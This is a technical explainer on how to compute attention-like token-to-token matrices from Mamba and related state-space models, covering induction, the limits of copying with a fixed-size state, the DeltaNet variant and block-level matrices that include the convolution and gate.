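# Attention-like scores from Mamba and other state-space models, and the search for induction and copying

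## State-space models, attention and induction

A state-space model (SSM) is a sequence model that reads its input one element at a time and stores information about past inputs in a fixed-size array of numbers, the state. At each step it updates the state linearly and computes an output from it. Control engineers used such models long before anyone applied them to text. The best-known SSM for language is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023).

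Most language models are transformers, which keep every earlier token and compute at each step how much weight to give each one. Researchers can inspect these attention weights for patterns, and one pattern, induction, has become a standard example of a mechanism traced inside a language model. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, but unrolling its recurrence produces a similar matrix. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that large hybrid models now combine attention with layers such as Mamba-2 and match pure transformers at much higher efficiency.

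### Attention and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at any position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into one score per vocabulary item and uses the scores to predict the next token.

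In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work independently. For each position i, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, it then computes

Aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ), taken over all positions j up to i

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of its row, so every weight is positive and each row of A sums to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors into rᵢ, then adds a linear function of rᵢ to the residual stream at position i. If Aᵢⱼ is 0.9, token j gets 90% of the weight at position i. Researchers can read Aᵢⱼ directly from the forward pass.

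A large attention weight can have little effect on a head's output. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head with nothing to match often puts its weight on a default token whose value vector is small. They therefore also plotted the weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

To compute attention, a transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

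### The recurrence, and what selection changes

An SSM replaces the growing store with a state of constant size. For a single channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's input, the recurrence is

hₜ = Ā hₜ₋₁ + B̄ xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is one number, the channel's input at token t, and hₜ is the state, a list of N numbers. The decay Ā sets how much of the old state remains after each step, B̄ sets how the new input enters the state, and C sets how the state determines the output. In Mamba, Ā is diagonal, so each of the N numbers decays at its own rate without mixing with the others. The largest original Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, has 5,120 channels per layer and N = 16, so its state is 81,920 numbers per layer regardless of the text's length.

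The bars over A and B are a trace of where the model comes from. Classical SSMs describe continuous time, with h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), and a step size Δ converts this into a rule for discrete tokens. Mamba's conversion is

Ā = exp(ΔA), B̄ = ΔB

The original paper gives a more complicated formula for B̄, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler one used here. Mamba keeps A negative and Δ positive, so every decay is between 0 and 1.

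Earlier SSMs used the same Ā, B̄ and C at every token, so how much an old token contributes to a later output depends only on its distance. Such a model can learn to repeat the token exactly ten steps back, but it cannot keep a name and drop the filler words around it. Gu and Dao instead computed Δ, B and C from the current input, which makes the model a selective SSM. They left A constant because the decay exp(ΔA) already varies from token to token through Δ.

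Δ therefore does two jobs at once. Take A = −1. With Δ = 0.01 the decay is 0.99 and the input enters with a factor of 0.01, so the token passes almost without trace. With Δ = 3 the decay is about 0.05 and the factor is 3: the step wipes out most of the old state and writes the new token strongly. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, and under the formula printed in their paper, the recurrence reduces to the gate of an older recurrent network,

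hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. Mamba cannot set forgetting and writing wholly apart. B gives it some independent control over what enters, and C over what leaves, but a fact survives in the state only if Δ stays small at the tokens that follow it.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) stress a further restriction in *Beyond State Capacity*. A layer computes Δ, B and C for a token from that token's own representation. If the token matters because of something a hundred tokens earlier, the layer can account for this only if previous layers have already carried that information into the token's representation.

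### The Mamba block

The recurrence sits inside a larger unit, the block, which a Mamba model repeats from bottom to top with no attention and no separate feed-forward layers. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write out the Mamba-1 block as a sequence of operations:

1. **Projection.** Two linear maps turn the normalised residual-stream vector into two vectors, x and z, each usually twice as wide as the residual stream.
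2. **Short convolution.** In each channel of x, a small filter replaces the current value with a weighted sum of that value and the values at the tokens just before it, usually three.
3. **SiLU.** The block applies the function u · sigmoid(u) to every number. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.
4. **Selective SSM.** From the result the block computes Δ, B and C, and then runs the recurrence in every channel separately. All channels share B and C, while Δ and A differ between channels. A direct term, a constant times the current input, joins the output.
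5. **Gate.** The block multiplies the SSM's output, number by number, by SiLU(z).
6. **Output projection.** A last linear map brings the vector back to the width of the residual stream, where the model adds it.

In a Mamba block, only the short convolution and the SSM carry information from one token to another, while the gate scales what has already arrived at a position. Gu and Dao tested gating and selection separately on a selective copying task, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among irrelevant ones. Nearly all of the ability to pick tokens by content came from selection. A non-selective SSM reached 18.3 per cent accuracy without a gate and 56.4 per cent inside the Mamba block, which includes one. A selective SSM reached 97.0 per cent without a gate and 99.8 per cent in the full Mamba block.

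Mamba-2 keeps this outline but simplifies the middle. Dao and Gu group the channels into heads of 64 or 128 and give each head a single decay at each token, where Mamba-1 has N separate decays in each channel. The block projects x, B, C and Δ in parallel from its input at the start, much as a transformer projects queries, keys and values. It also adds a normalisation between the gate and the output projection, because larger models had trained unstably without one. The new structure is slightly less expressive but suits modern chips far better, so Mamba-2 can use a state eight times as large or more.

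The short convolution matters for induction, but Mamba-3 can do without it. Its recurrence writes a mixture of the current and previous tokens' inputs into the state, which amounts to a two-token convolution inside the SSM. Lahoti and colleagues found that this mixing, together with bias terms added to B and C, could replace the separate convolution.

### Induction

Induction is predicting that token B will follow token A because B followed A earlier in the text. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" on the first page, a model that performs induction raises the probability of "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens, where knowing which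 words usually go together doesn't help.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers without feed-forward layers perform induction. One attention head is not enough, because to find B, the head at the second A must favour a position based on the token *before* it, but an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions being compared. The circuit therefore uses two heads in different layers. For example, suppose the first "Harry" is at position 5, "Potter" is at position 6 and the second "Harry" is at position 40.

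A head in the earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends mostly to the position just before the current one. At position 6 it copies information about "Harry" into the residual stream, so the vector there holds both "Potter" and a record of the token before it. A head in the later layer, the induction head, builds its keys from that record. Its query at position 40 represents "Harry" and best matches the key at position 6. The head therefore attends to position 6, and the value vector from position 6 carries "Potter" to position 40, where it raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. Matching the prefix and copying what followed are separate operations, and an induction head must do both. On a repeated sequence, prefix matching appears in the attention matrix as a stripe parallel to the diagonal.

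Olsson and colleagues then argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability in 34 transformers as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer transformers showed neither change. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, and they described the evidence there as correlational.

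Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested few-shot learning, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task. Performance depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The same removals did affect the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. Induction heads remain the best-understood way for a transformer to repeat its context, but finding induction in a model, including Mamba, does not explain everything the model learns from a prompt.

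In one 2022 experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that each key became a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, because they no longer needed a previous-token head. Mamba's short convolution provides a similar mixture in every layer.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, turn this observation into a proof. They strip a Mamba layer down to linear projections, a two-token convolution and a recurrence whose decay is 1. The convolution places the previous token beside the current one. They choose B so that it picks out the previous token, and C so that it picks out the current one. The layer's output at token t is then

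yₜ = Σ_τ x_τ ⟨x_{τ−1}, xₜ⟩

where τ runs over the positions up to t. If the tokens are mutually orthogonal vectors, the inner product in brackets is 1 where the token before position τ equals the current token, and 0 everywhere else. When the current token has occurred once before, the sum leaves exactly the token that followed it. B has served as the key and C as the query, and a single layer has performed induction. The theorem establishes that suitable parameters exist for a simplified layer, and says nothing by itself about what training puts into a full Mamba with its decay, SiLU and gate.

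### Why copying is hard with a fixed-size state

The construction is exact only when the state is very large. To repeat a long passage, a transformer can look up the stored keys and values of every token in it, while an SSM can use only the information still in its state.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) states the limit precisely for any model with a fixed-size state. The model reads a random string of L tokens, each drawn from an alphabet of D, and must then write it out. Once the string has ended, the answer depends on the state alone, so a model with S possible states can give at most S different answers. There are Dᴸ equally likely strings, so the model must fail on at least a fraction 1 − S/Dᴸ of them. To succeed even half the time, it needs a memory that grows in proportion to L. The paper also constructs a two-layer transformer that copies strings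 whose length is exponential in its number of heads. This transformer finds where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and outputs the token that came next, which is induction with a longer prefix. Its memory also grows with the string, as any standard transformer's does.

The requirement is milder for recalling separate facts. Koren and colleagues show that a layer's state must grow linearly with the number of facts in the context but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

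These bounds still allow a fixed-size state to store a lot of text. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the state of a single layer in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has about eighty times as many numbers. Trained models fall well short of this capacity. When asked for one person's number from a synthetic phone book, a 410-million-parameter Pythia transformer did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba if the book had at least 70 entries. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, which Mamba models generally predict slightly better than Pythia models of the same size.

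Gu and Dao's own test of induction is compatible with this result, although Mamba did well on it. They trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested it on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens. It answered perfectly at every length, and no other architecture in the comparison stayed accurate beyond twice the training length (the attention models could not be run past 16,384 tokens because of memory limits). The task only requires the model to hold one relevant token and ignore all the others, and a small state is enough for that, provided Δ stays near zero in between. The test shows that Mamba can select a token over a very long distance, but it doesn't measure how much text Mamba can repeat.

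Limited capacity does not explain every failure, though. If the question comes before the phone book, the model needs to store only one entry, so the storage problem should mostly disappear. Yarden and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 still became less accurate as the book grew. Putting one marker word before the wanted entry more than doubled its accuracy on long books. Researchers also disagree about how much the capacity limit matters in practice. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) cites later work in which external tools make up for weak copying, much as people rely on notes.

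These experiments all measure outputs. A correct "Potter" on a repeated random sequence shows that the information got through, but not which layers carried it, whether the short convolution replaced the previous-token head, or whether any part of the model matches prefixes. In a transformer, one would start by inspecting the attention matrices and then remove the suspected heads. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) made the first step possible for Mamba by extracting comparable matrices. Those of a 130-million-parameter Mamba looked similar to those of a Pythia transformer of about the same size, but visual similarity is weak evidence for a mechanism. The open questions are whether Mamba performs induction and whether the weights it gives to earlier tokens are enough to show it.

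## Computing the token-to-token matrix of a Mamba layer

A Mamba-1 layer never computes each earlier token's contribution to a later output, because its state holds all earlier tokens mixed together. The model's parameters and the input text still determine these contributions exactly, and *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf) shows how to calculate the matrix that contains them. Dao and Gu derived the same matrix while looking for faster ways to train SSMs.

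### Unrolling the recurrence

In a selective SSM the parameters change from token to token, so each of them needs an index. For one channel the recurrence is

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

The state starts at zero. Substituting each step into the next gives

h₁ = B̄₁x₁

h₂ = Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂

h₃ = Ā₃Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + Ā₃B̄₂x₂ + B̄₃x₃

Every step multiplies what is already in the state by the new decay and adds one term. Reading the state at position i with Cᵢ therefore gives a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

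yᵢ = Σⱼ α(i,j) xⱼ, for j ≤ i

α(i,j) = Cᵢ (Āᵢ Āᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Āⱼ₊₁) B̄ⱼ

The product runs over tokens j+1 through i. When i = j the product is empty, so α(i,i) = CᵢB̄ᵢ. For a text of L tokens, these weights form an L × L lower-triangular matrix, called the implicit attention matrix. The SSM's direct term adds the same constant to each diagonal entry. At this stage, α does not include the short convolution, the gate or the rest of the block.

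The equation y = αx holds exactly, but only for the text that produced α. The layer computes Δ, B and C from the same inputs that α multiplies, so an entry α(i,j) gives the part of the output that came from xⱼ in one forward pass. It can't be used to predict the output with a different token at position j. Changing that token would change the key at j, the parameters of the next few tokens (through the convolution) and the weight of every token before j, because the decay at j is a factor in all of those weights. Attention weights also depend on the text, so they have a similar limitation.

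### Query, key and decay

Because Ā is diagonal, the N coordinates of the state never mix, and the formula splits into N terms:

α(i,j) = Σₘ Cᵢ[m] · exp(A[m](Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δᵢ)) · Δⱼ Bⱼ[m]

Cᵢ, which depends on the reading position i, acts as the query, and ΔⱼBⱼ, which depends on the position j where the token was written to the state, acts as the key. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) splits the key into a direction Bⱼ, which determines how well the token matches the query, and a write strength Δⱼ.

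The exponential in the middle means that every token between the two positions reduces the weight, by an amount that depends on that token's own Δ. A single token with a large Δ can therefore reduce the weights of all earlier tokens to almost zero, however well they match the query. Attention has no counterpart to this factor. An attention score depends on the two positions, and the tokens between them affect the weight only through the softmax.

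Mamba computes Δ by applying softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, to a linear projection of the input. Ali and colleagues also give a simplified version that replaces softplus with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In this version, a token with a negative projection neither writes to the state nor erases anything from it. The simplification is useful for understanding selection but not for calculating the matrix, because at a projection of zero softplus gives 0.69 and ReLU gives 0.

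The differences from an attention matrix affect how one can read α:

- **No softmax.** The rows do not sum to 1. A row can be zero throughout or have very large entries, so the same value can be a large share of one row and a small share of another.
- **Signed entries.** B and C can point in opposite directions, which makes the weight negative. A sum over tokens or channels can then come out near zero although each term is large.
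- **Many matrices.** An attention head has one matrix for all the coordinates of its values. Mamba-1 has one for each channel, and each of those is a sum over N state coordinates.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, every layer has 5,120 such matrices, one per channel, and each is the sum of 16 matrices. The channels in a layer share B and C and differ only in A and Δ, so their matrices are related. Ali and colleagues conclude that the matrices of a layer follow a common pattern. Getting a single number per pair of tokens still requires combining them, usually by averaging over channels.

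Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled the results before comparing pictures of Mamba's matrices with pictures of a transformer's. The pictures therefore don't show the signs or original sizes of the entries, which is another reason not to read much into the resemblance.

The decay can also hide the match between query and key. Jiang and colleagues tried to discard most of the visual tokens in long videos, using a 12-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers. They first ranked tokens by |α| and kept about a quarter of them, which lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 percentage points, depending on which Mamba layers they used for the ranking. In some layers, the decay had pushed the weights of early frames almost to zero regardless of their content. When they ranked tokens by the product of query and key alone, without the decay, and pruned at every layer,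 average accuracy did not fall. The near-zero α values correctly reflected how little those layers carried forward from the early frames, but they were a poor measure of which tokens mattered for the question.

### A worked example

In this example, a single layer with a decay of 0.9 at every step processes the text A B C A. The key at each position encodes the previous token and the query encodes the current one, using orthogonal unit vectors a, b and c for the tokens A, B and C. The first position has no previous token, so its key is zero.

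| Position | Token | Key | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | a |
| 2 | B | a | b |
| 3 | C | b | c |
| 4 | A | c | a |

The weight α(i,j) is the dot product of query i and key j, multiplied by 0.9 once for each step from j to i. The dot product is 1 if the two vectors are the same and 0 otherwise. At or below the diagonal, only the query at position 4 and the key at position 2 match. They are two steps apart, so α(4,2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and all other entries are zero.

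The recurrence gives the same answer. After position 2 the state is a·x₂. By position 4 it is 0.81a·x₂ + 0.9b·x₃ + c·x₄, and multiplying this by the query a gives 0.81x₂. At the second A, the layer has retrieved the input at B, the token that followed the first A, so a single layer produces an induction pattern. The example repeats the construction of Koren and colleagues with a decay added. In both, the short convolution lets a key carry the previous token.

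A softmax over the same products would give a different matrix. In row 4 the products are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so a softmax would put a weight of 0.48 on B and about 0.17 on each of the others. A trained head would put more of the weight on B by using vectors with larger norms. In the first three rows, where nothing matches, a softmax would spread its weight evenly, while α is zero.

The decay matters more as the distance grows. In the earlier example, "Potter" is at position 6 and the second "Harry" is at position 40, so 34 decays are multiplied together. If each decay is 0.9, the resulting weight is 0.028, and if each is 0.99, it is 0.71. A long distance therefore requires a small Δ, but Δ also scales the key, so a small Δ shrinks the key unless B is larger. With A = −1, a decay of 0.9 means Δ ≈ 0.105, so B must have a length of about 9.5 for the key ΔB to have length 1. The example doesn't show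 this because it fixes the length of the key.

### Extracting the matrix from a trained model

For Mamba-1, one row of the matrix takes four steps in each layer:

1. Run the model on the text and record Δ, B, C and x at the point where they enter the recurrence. All four come after the convolution, and Δ also comes after its softplus.
2. Choose an output position i, and for each channel and state coordinate set a running sum s to zero.
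3. Go backwards from j = i to j = 1. At each j, compute Σₘ Cᵢ[m] · exp(s[m]) · Δⱼ Bⱼ[m] and store it as α(i,j), then add ΔⱼA[m] to s[m].
4. Multiply the finished row by x, add the direct term, and compare the result with the SSM's own output at position i, before the gate.

The running sum in step 3 is the logarithm of the accumulated decay. The reliable way to compute it is to add up the logarithms separately for each segment and never subtract, which going backwards along a row does automatically. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a companion post to the Mamba-2 paper, describes in detail the numerical problems this avoids. Computing one cumulative product of the decays and obtaining the others as ratios fails because a thousand decays of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. Taking differences between cumulative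 sums of logarithms is better but still fails, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision. According to the post, training without the reliable method produced invalid numbers immediately.

Going backwards also saves time. Computing every product from scratch takes on the order of D·L²·N operations for a single row in each layer, where D is the number of channels. Ali and colleagues note that reusing the previous product reduces this to D·L·N, or about 82 million operations per layer for a thousand tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. One row is often enough, because the prediction under study is usually at one position. For the same text, one layer's complete matrices have about 5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Their size grows with the square of the text's length, which Ali and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

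The two results compared in step 4 should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, one likely cause is using the published formula for B̄ instead of the released code's B̄ = ΔB. The two formulas nearly agree for small Δ, but with A = −1 and Δ = 3, the published formula gives 0.95B and the code gives 3B.

Agreement on one input is a weak test, though, because many different matrices turn the same x into the same y. If no xᵢ is zero, a diagonal matrix with entries yᵢ/xᵢ would pass, even though it contains no information about earlier tokens. A stricter check is to hold the recorded Δ, B and C fixed and run the recurrence on an input that is 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere. The output, without the direct term, must equal column j of α. In Mamba-2 the ordinary check is already stronger, since the same matrix must reproduce the output of every channel in a head.

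### Mamba-2 and linear attention

Mamba-2 uses a single decay aₜ for all N coordinates of a head, so the decay moves outside the sum:

α(i,j) = (aᵢ aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁) · (Cᵢ · Bⱼ)

Dao and Gu write the matrix as M = L ∘ CBᵀ, where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and L contains the products of decays. They absorb Δ into B. Each head has one matrix, shared by its 64 or 128 channels, which makes Mamba-2 much easier to inspect than Mamba-1. The released Mamba-2 code passes B and C through the short convolution together with x, so one again has to record B and C after the convolution.

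This is the formula for linear attention with a different mask. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and computes (L ∘ QKᵀ)V, where L has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. Mamba-2 uses the same formula, with C as Q, B as K and x as V, but replaces the ones in L with products of decays. Dao and Gu compare this mask to the positional information in a transformer, except that the effective distance between two tokens depends on the text.

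The same output can be computed with two orders of multiplication. Multiplying queries by keys first produces the L × L matrix, and the compute required grows with the square of the length. If keys are multiplied by values first and the results are added up along the text, they form the state, and compute grows only linearly. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* derives this equivalence starting from state-space models and again starting from attention, and Dao and Gu call it state-space duality. Their training algorithm uses both orders by cutting the text into chunks, computing the matrix within each chunk, and passing a state from one chunk to the next. Mamba-2's normal computation therefore produces parts of the implicit attention matrix.

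Dao and Gu also prove that any block taken from on or below the matrix's diagonal has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) at most N. This bound also applies to Mamba-1, and it limits induction. If a text consists of K different tokens followed by the same K tokens again, perfect induction on the second half would produce a stripe with one non-zero entry per row, each in a different column. A block containing this stripe has rank of about K, so a single Mamba-1 channel with N = 16 can produce an exact stripe for only about 16 tokens. An approximate stripe can be longer, but it puts some weight on the wrong tokens. Softmax attention has no comparable limit, because reproducing its exponential with a linear product of queries and keys would take infinitely many coordinates.

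The formula needs two changes for Mamba-3. According to *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on the model's design, each token enters the state twice, once at its own step and once at the next, so the mask gains a second term for every earlier token. The model also rotates the state by an angle that depends on the input. These rotations can be moved into B and C. This keeps the form of query, key and mask, but the match between two tokens now depends on the accumulated rotation between them.

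### When the transition is not diagonal

In both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, old information fades at a rate that has nothing to do with whether the new token is similar to it. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, erases more selectively. Before it writes a value v under a key k, it removes some of what the state already stores under that key. With a write strength β between 0 and 1, the update and output are

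Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical layer that passes queries, keys and values through short convolutions, then scales the queries and keys to length 1. These keys can also contain information from the previous token.

The update is still linear in S, so it unrolls in the same way. Writing Pₜ for I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ,

α(i,j) = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Pⱼ₊₁ Pⱼ₊₂ ⋯ Pᵢ qᵢ

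Every coordinate of the value follows the same rule with the same key (*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, 2026), so there is still one number per pair of tokens and one matrix per head. But the P's are matrices whose order matters, so sums of logarithms no longer work. To compute row i, one starts with u = qᵢ and goes backwards through the tokens. At each position j, one stores βⱼ(kⱼ · u) and then subtracts βⱼkⱼ(kⱼ · u) from u. The computation per row still grows linearly with the length of the text.

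The text A B A C A shows the difference, with keys and queries as in the worked example. The final A matches the keys at B and C, because both tokens followed an A. With a constant decay of 0.9, the weights are 0.73 on B and 0.9 on C, so the output is a mixture of the two. With DeltaNet and β = 1, writing C erases B because they have the same key, so the weights are 0 on B and 1 on C.

Keys in a trained model overlap, which makes the entries harder to interpret. If a token's key is orthogonal to the query and a later token's key lies at 45° to both, then with β = 1 the earlier token gets a weight of −0.5. This weight comes entirely from the later token's correction of the state, so an entry can no longer be read as a match multiplied by a decay. The correction also doesn't remove all interference between keys. In a three-token example with overlapping keys, *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) shows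 that linear attention gets two of three answers wrong and DeltaNet gets one wrong, and proves that DeltaNet and Mamba-2 must each get at least one wrong.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet adds a decay for the whole state, which lets it clear memory quickly but makes its forgetting less selective. This decay is a single number per token, so we can factor it out of the product and keep a running sum of its logarithms, as before.

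### What the matrix implies about expressive power

Ali and colleagues use α to prove two theorems, one of which separates selective SSMs from earlier ones. S4, the best-known earlier SSM, has constant parameters, so the formula reduces to α(i,j) = C Āⁱ⁻ʲ B̄, which mixes tokens the same way for every input. Some later models multiply the result by a gate computed from the input, but this only scales whole rows of the matrix. In a selective SSM, every factor in the formula depends on the input.

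This follows from the formula and shows why fixed mixing cannot produce induction in one layer. In the sequence A B C A, a fixed matrix that brings B to position 4 must also bring A to position 3, since both are two steps back. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that input-dependent mixing is crucial for in-context learning.

Whether a layer selects by content depends on where one draws its boundary, because a fixed recurrence can be part of a layer that does. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) proved that a recurrence with constant decays can exactly reproduce linear attention if it has multiplicative gates at its input and output. The input gates multiply keys by values, units with a decay of 1 add up the products, units with a decay of 0 hold the current query, and the output gates multiply the sums by the query. They then trained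 a network with 100 recurrent units to imitate a small linear attention layer. After training, they could remove 86 units without changing what the network computed, which left the 14 that their most compact construction requires.

The other, more ambitious theorem states that one channel of a selective SSM can express every function that a single attention head can, but a head cannot express every function that a channel can. To prove the first part, Ali and colleagues set the decay to 1, so that α(i,j) becomes CᵢBⱼ, a query multiplied by a key. They leave out attention's softmax on the grounds that it normalises values and adds no expressive power. This is hard to accept, because the exponential lets attention exceed the rank limit, and no choice of B and C in a channel with fixed N can reproduce a softmax matrix of higher rank. The proof also ignores how Mamba obtains its decay from Δ.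 In the real model, a decay of exactly 1 requires Δ = 0, which prevents the token from writing to the state, so a channel can only approximate the construction.

The proof of the reverse direction uses a counting task. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of ones. A recurrence that multiplies its state by the current input and then adds that input solves the task, because each zero resets the count. The printed proof omits the multiplication, without which the count would never reset. A single attention head fails on strings of length three. The strings 0 1 1 and 1 0 1 require the answers 2 and 1 at the last position, but both end in 1 and contain the same digits, so the head must give the same answer to both. The head in the proof lacks the positional information that transformers normally have, so the example is weak evidence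 about what transformers can compute.

Ali and colleagues narrowed their wording between versions. In the 2024 version, they described α as a variant of causal self-attention and stated the theorem for a "transformer head". In the 2025 ACL version, they call α a variant of causal linear attention. In an appendix to that version, they describe selective SSM layers as more expressive than causal linear attention and "not strictly less expressive than Softmax attention". The theorem in the main text still refers to any attention head, but the proof supports only the appendix's wording, and only for heads without positional information.

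## Including the convolution, the gate and the normalisation

The implicit attention matrix α relates the recurrence's inputs to its outputs, but the rest of the Mamba block changes both. The short convolution and SiLU act before the recurrence, so column j of α refers to a mixture of token j and the few tokens before it. After the recurrence, the gate and, in Mamba-2, the normalisation rescale row i before the output projection. A large entry in α can have little effect because the gate is near zero, or it can appear in one token's column when most of the information came from a neighbouring token.

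### How the convolution smears an entry

In the earlier example A B C A, the only non-zero entry of α was α(4,2) = 0.81, which put all the weight on B. Now suppose the short convolution weights the current token by 0.8 and the previous one by 0.2. The keys and queries stay the same, and SiLU and the gate are left out for now. From here on, x stands for the channel's values before the convolution. At position 2 the recurrence receives 0.8x₂ + 0.2x₁, and α(4,2) multiplies the whole sum. The weight on B is therefore 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the weight on the first A is 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162.

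With the weights reversed, B gets 0.162 and the first A gets 0.648. The layer then mostly retrieves A, the token it has just read, which is useless for induction. Yet α is the same in both cases and looks like perfect induction. Mamba's usual filter covers four tokens, so a value can come from up to three positions before the column where α shows it.

The single-layer recall circuit of Koren and colleagues contains both kinds of channel. Its input projection makes two copies of each token's vector, and the convolution shifts one copy back by one position and leaves the other in place. The recurrence applies the same weights to both copies, so at the second A it retrieves the first A in half of the channels and B in the other half. The output projection then discards the half containing A. A matrix that included the convolution and averaged over channels would divide the weight evenly between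 A and B, although only B reaches the residual stream. The circuit needs the shift, since recall in a simplified Mamba failed completely without the convolution.

### The block matrix

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend α to nearly the whole block. They leave out the first and last linear maps, which mix channels but not tokens, and write every remaining operation on a channel as an L × L matrix:

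- **M, the convolution.** The filter's weight for the current token stands on the diagonal, and its weights for the previous tokens stand on the diagonals just below.
- **Z, the activation.** SiLU(u) equals u · sigmoid(u), so multiplying by a diagonal matrix of the sigmoids gives the same result as applying SiLU. The sigmoids come from the convolution's output on the text in question.
- **α, the recurrence.** This is the matrix from the previous section.
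- **W, the gate.** Another diagonal matrix holds SiLU(z) for each token.

Multiplying them in the order in which the block applies them gives the block matrix:

H = W α Z M

If f₀ is the filter's weight for the current token, f₁ its weight for the previous one, and so on, each entry is

H(i,j) = Wᵢ · Σₛ α(i, j+s) · Zⱼ₊ₛ · fₛ

where s runs from 0 to 3 and j+s may not exceed i. One row of H therefore needs only the same row of α and a few multiplications per entry.

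The published formula omits two small terms. The first is the SSM's direct term, which must be added to the diagonal of α before the multiplication. The second comes from the convolution's bias b, a constant added in each channel. Zimerman and colleagues ignore biases, but this one adds W α Z b to the output, a contribution that can't be attributed to any token. Without both terms, Hx won't match the block's actual output before the final projection.

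Within a single channel, the gate multiplies each row by one number, so it doesn't change how the row divides its weight among tokens. The gate matters when combining channels, because a channel with a perfect induction stripe and a gate near zero contributes almost nothing, but an average of the α matrices would still count it in full. The gate's SiLU can also fall to about −0.28, which reverses the sign of a row.

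For Mamba-2, Zimerman and colleagues add another diagonal matrix, N, at the front, giving H = N W α Z M. N contains the factors by which the normalisation scales each head at each token. The block computes these factors from many channels, so a few channels with large outputs can shrink all the others in their group. The paper's formula divides by the standard deviation after subtracting the mean, but Mamba-2 uses root-mean-square normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean. It is therefore safer to record the factors from the running model than to calculate them from the formula.

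In the paper's 2024 preprint, Zimerman and colleagues tested how much each part affects the result by removing parts from the matrix calculation for a small vision Mamba. They turned the results into relevance maps for images and measured how well the maps matched the outlines of objects.

| Parts included in the matrix | Overlap with the object (mean IoU, %) |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| All except the SiLU factor | 62.4 |
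| All except the gate | 55.8 |
| Recurrence only | 53.2 |
| All except the convolution | 50.6 |

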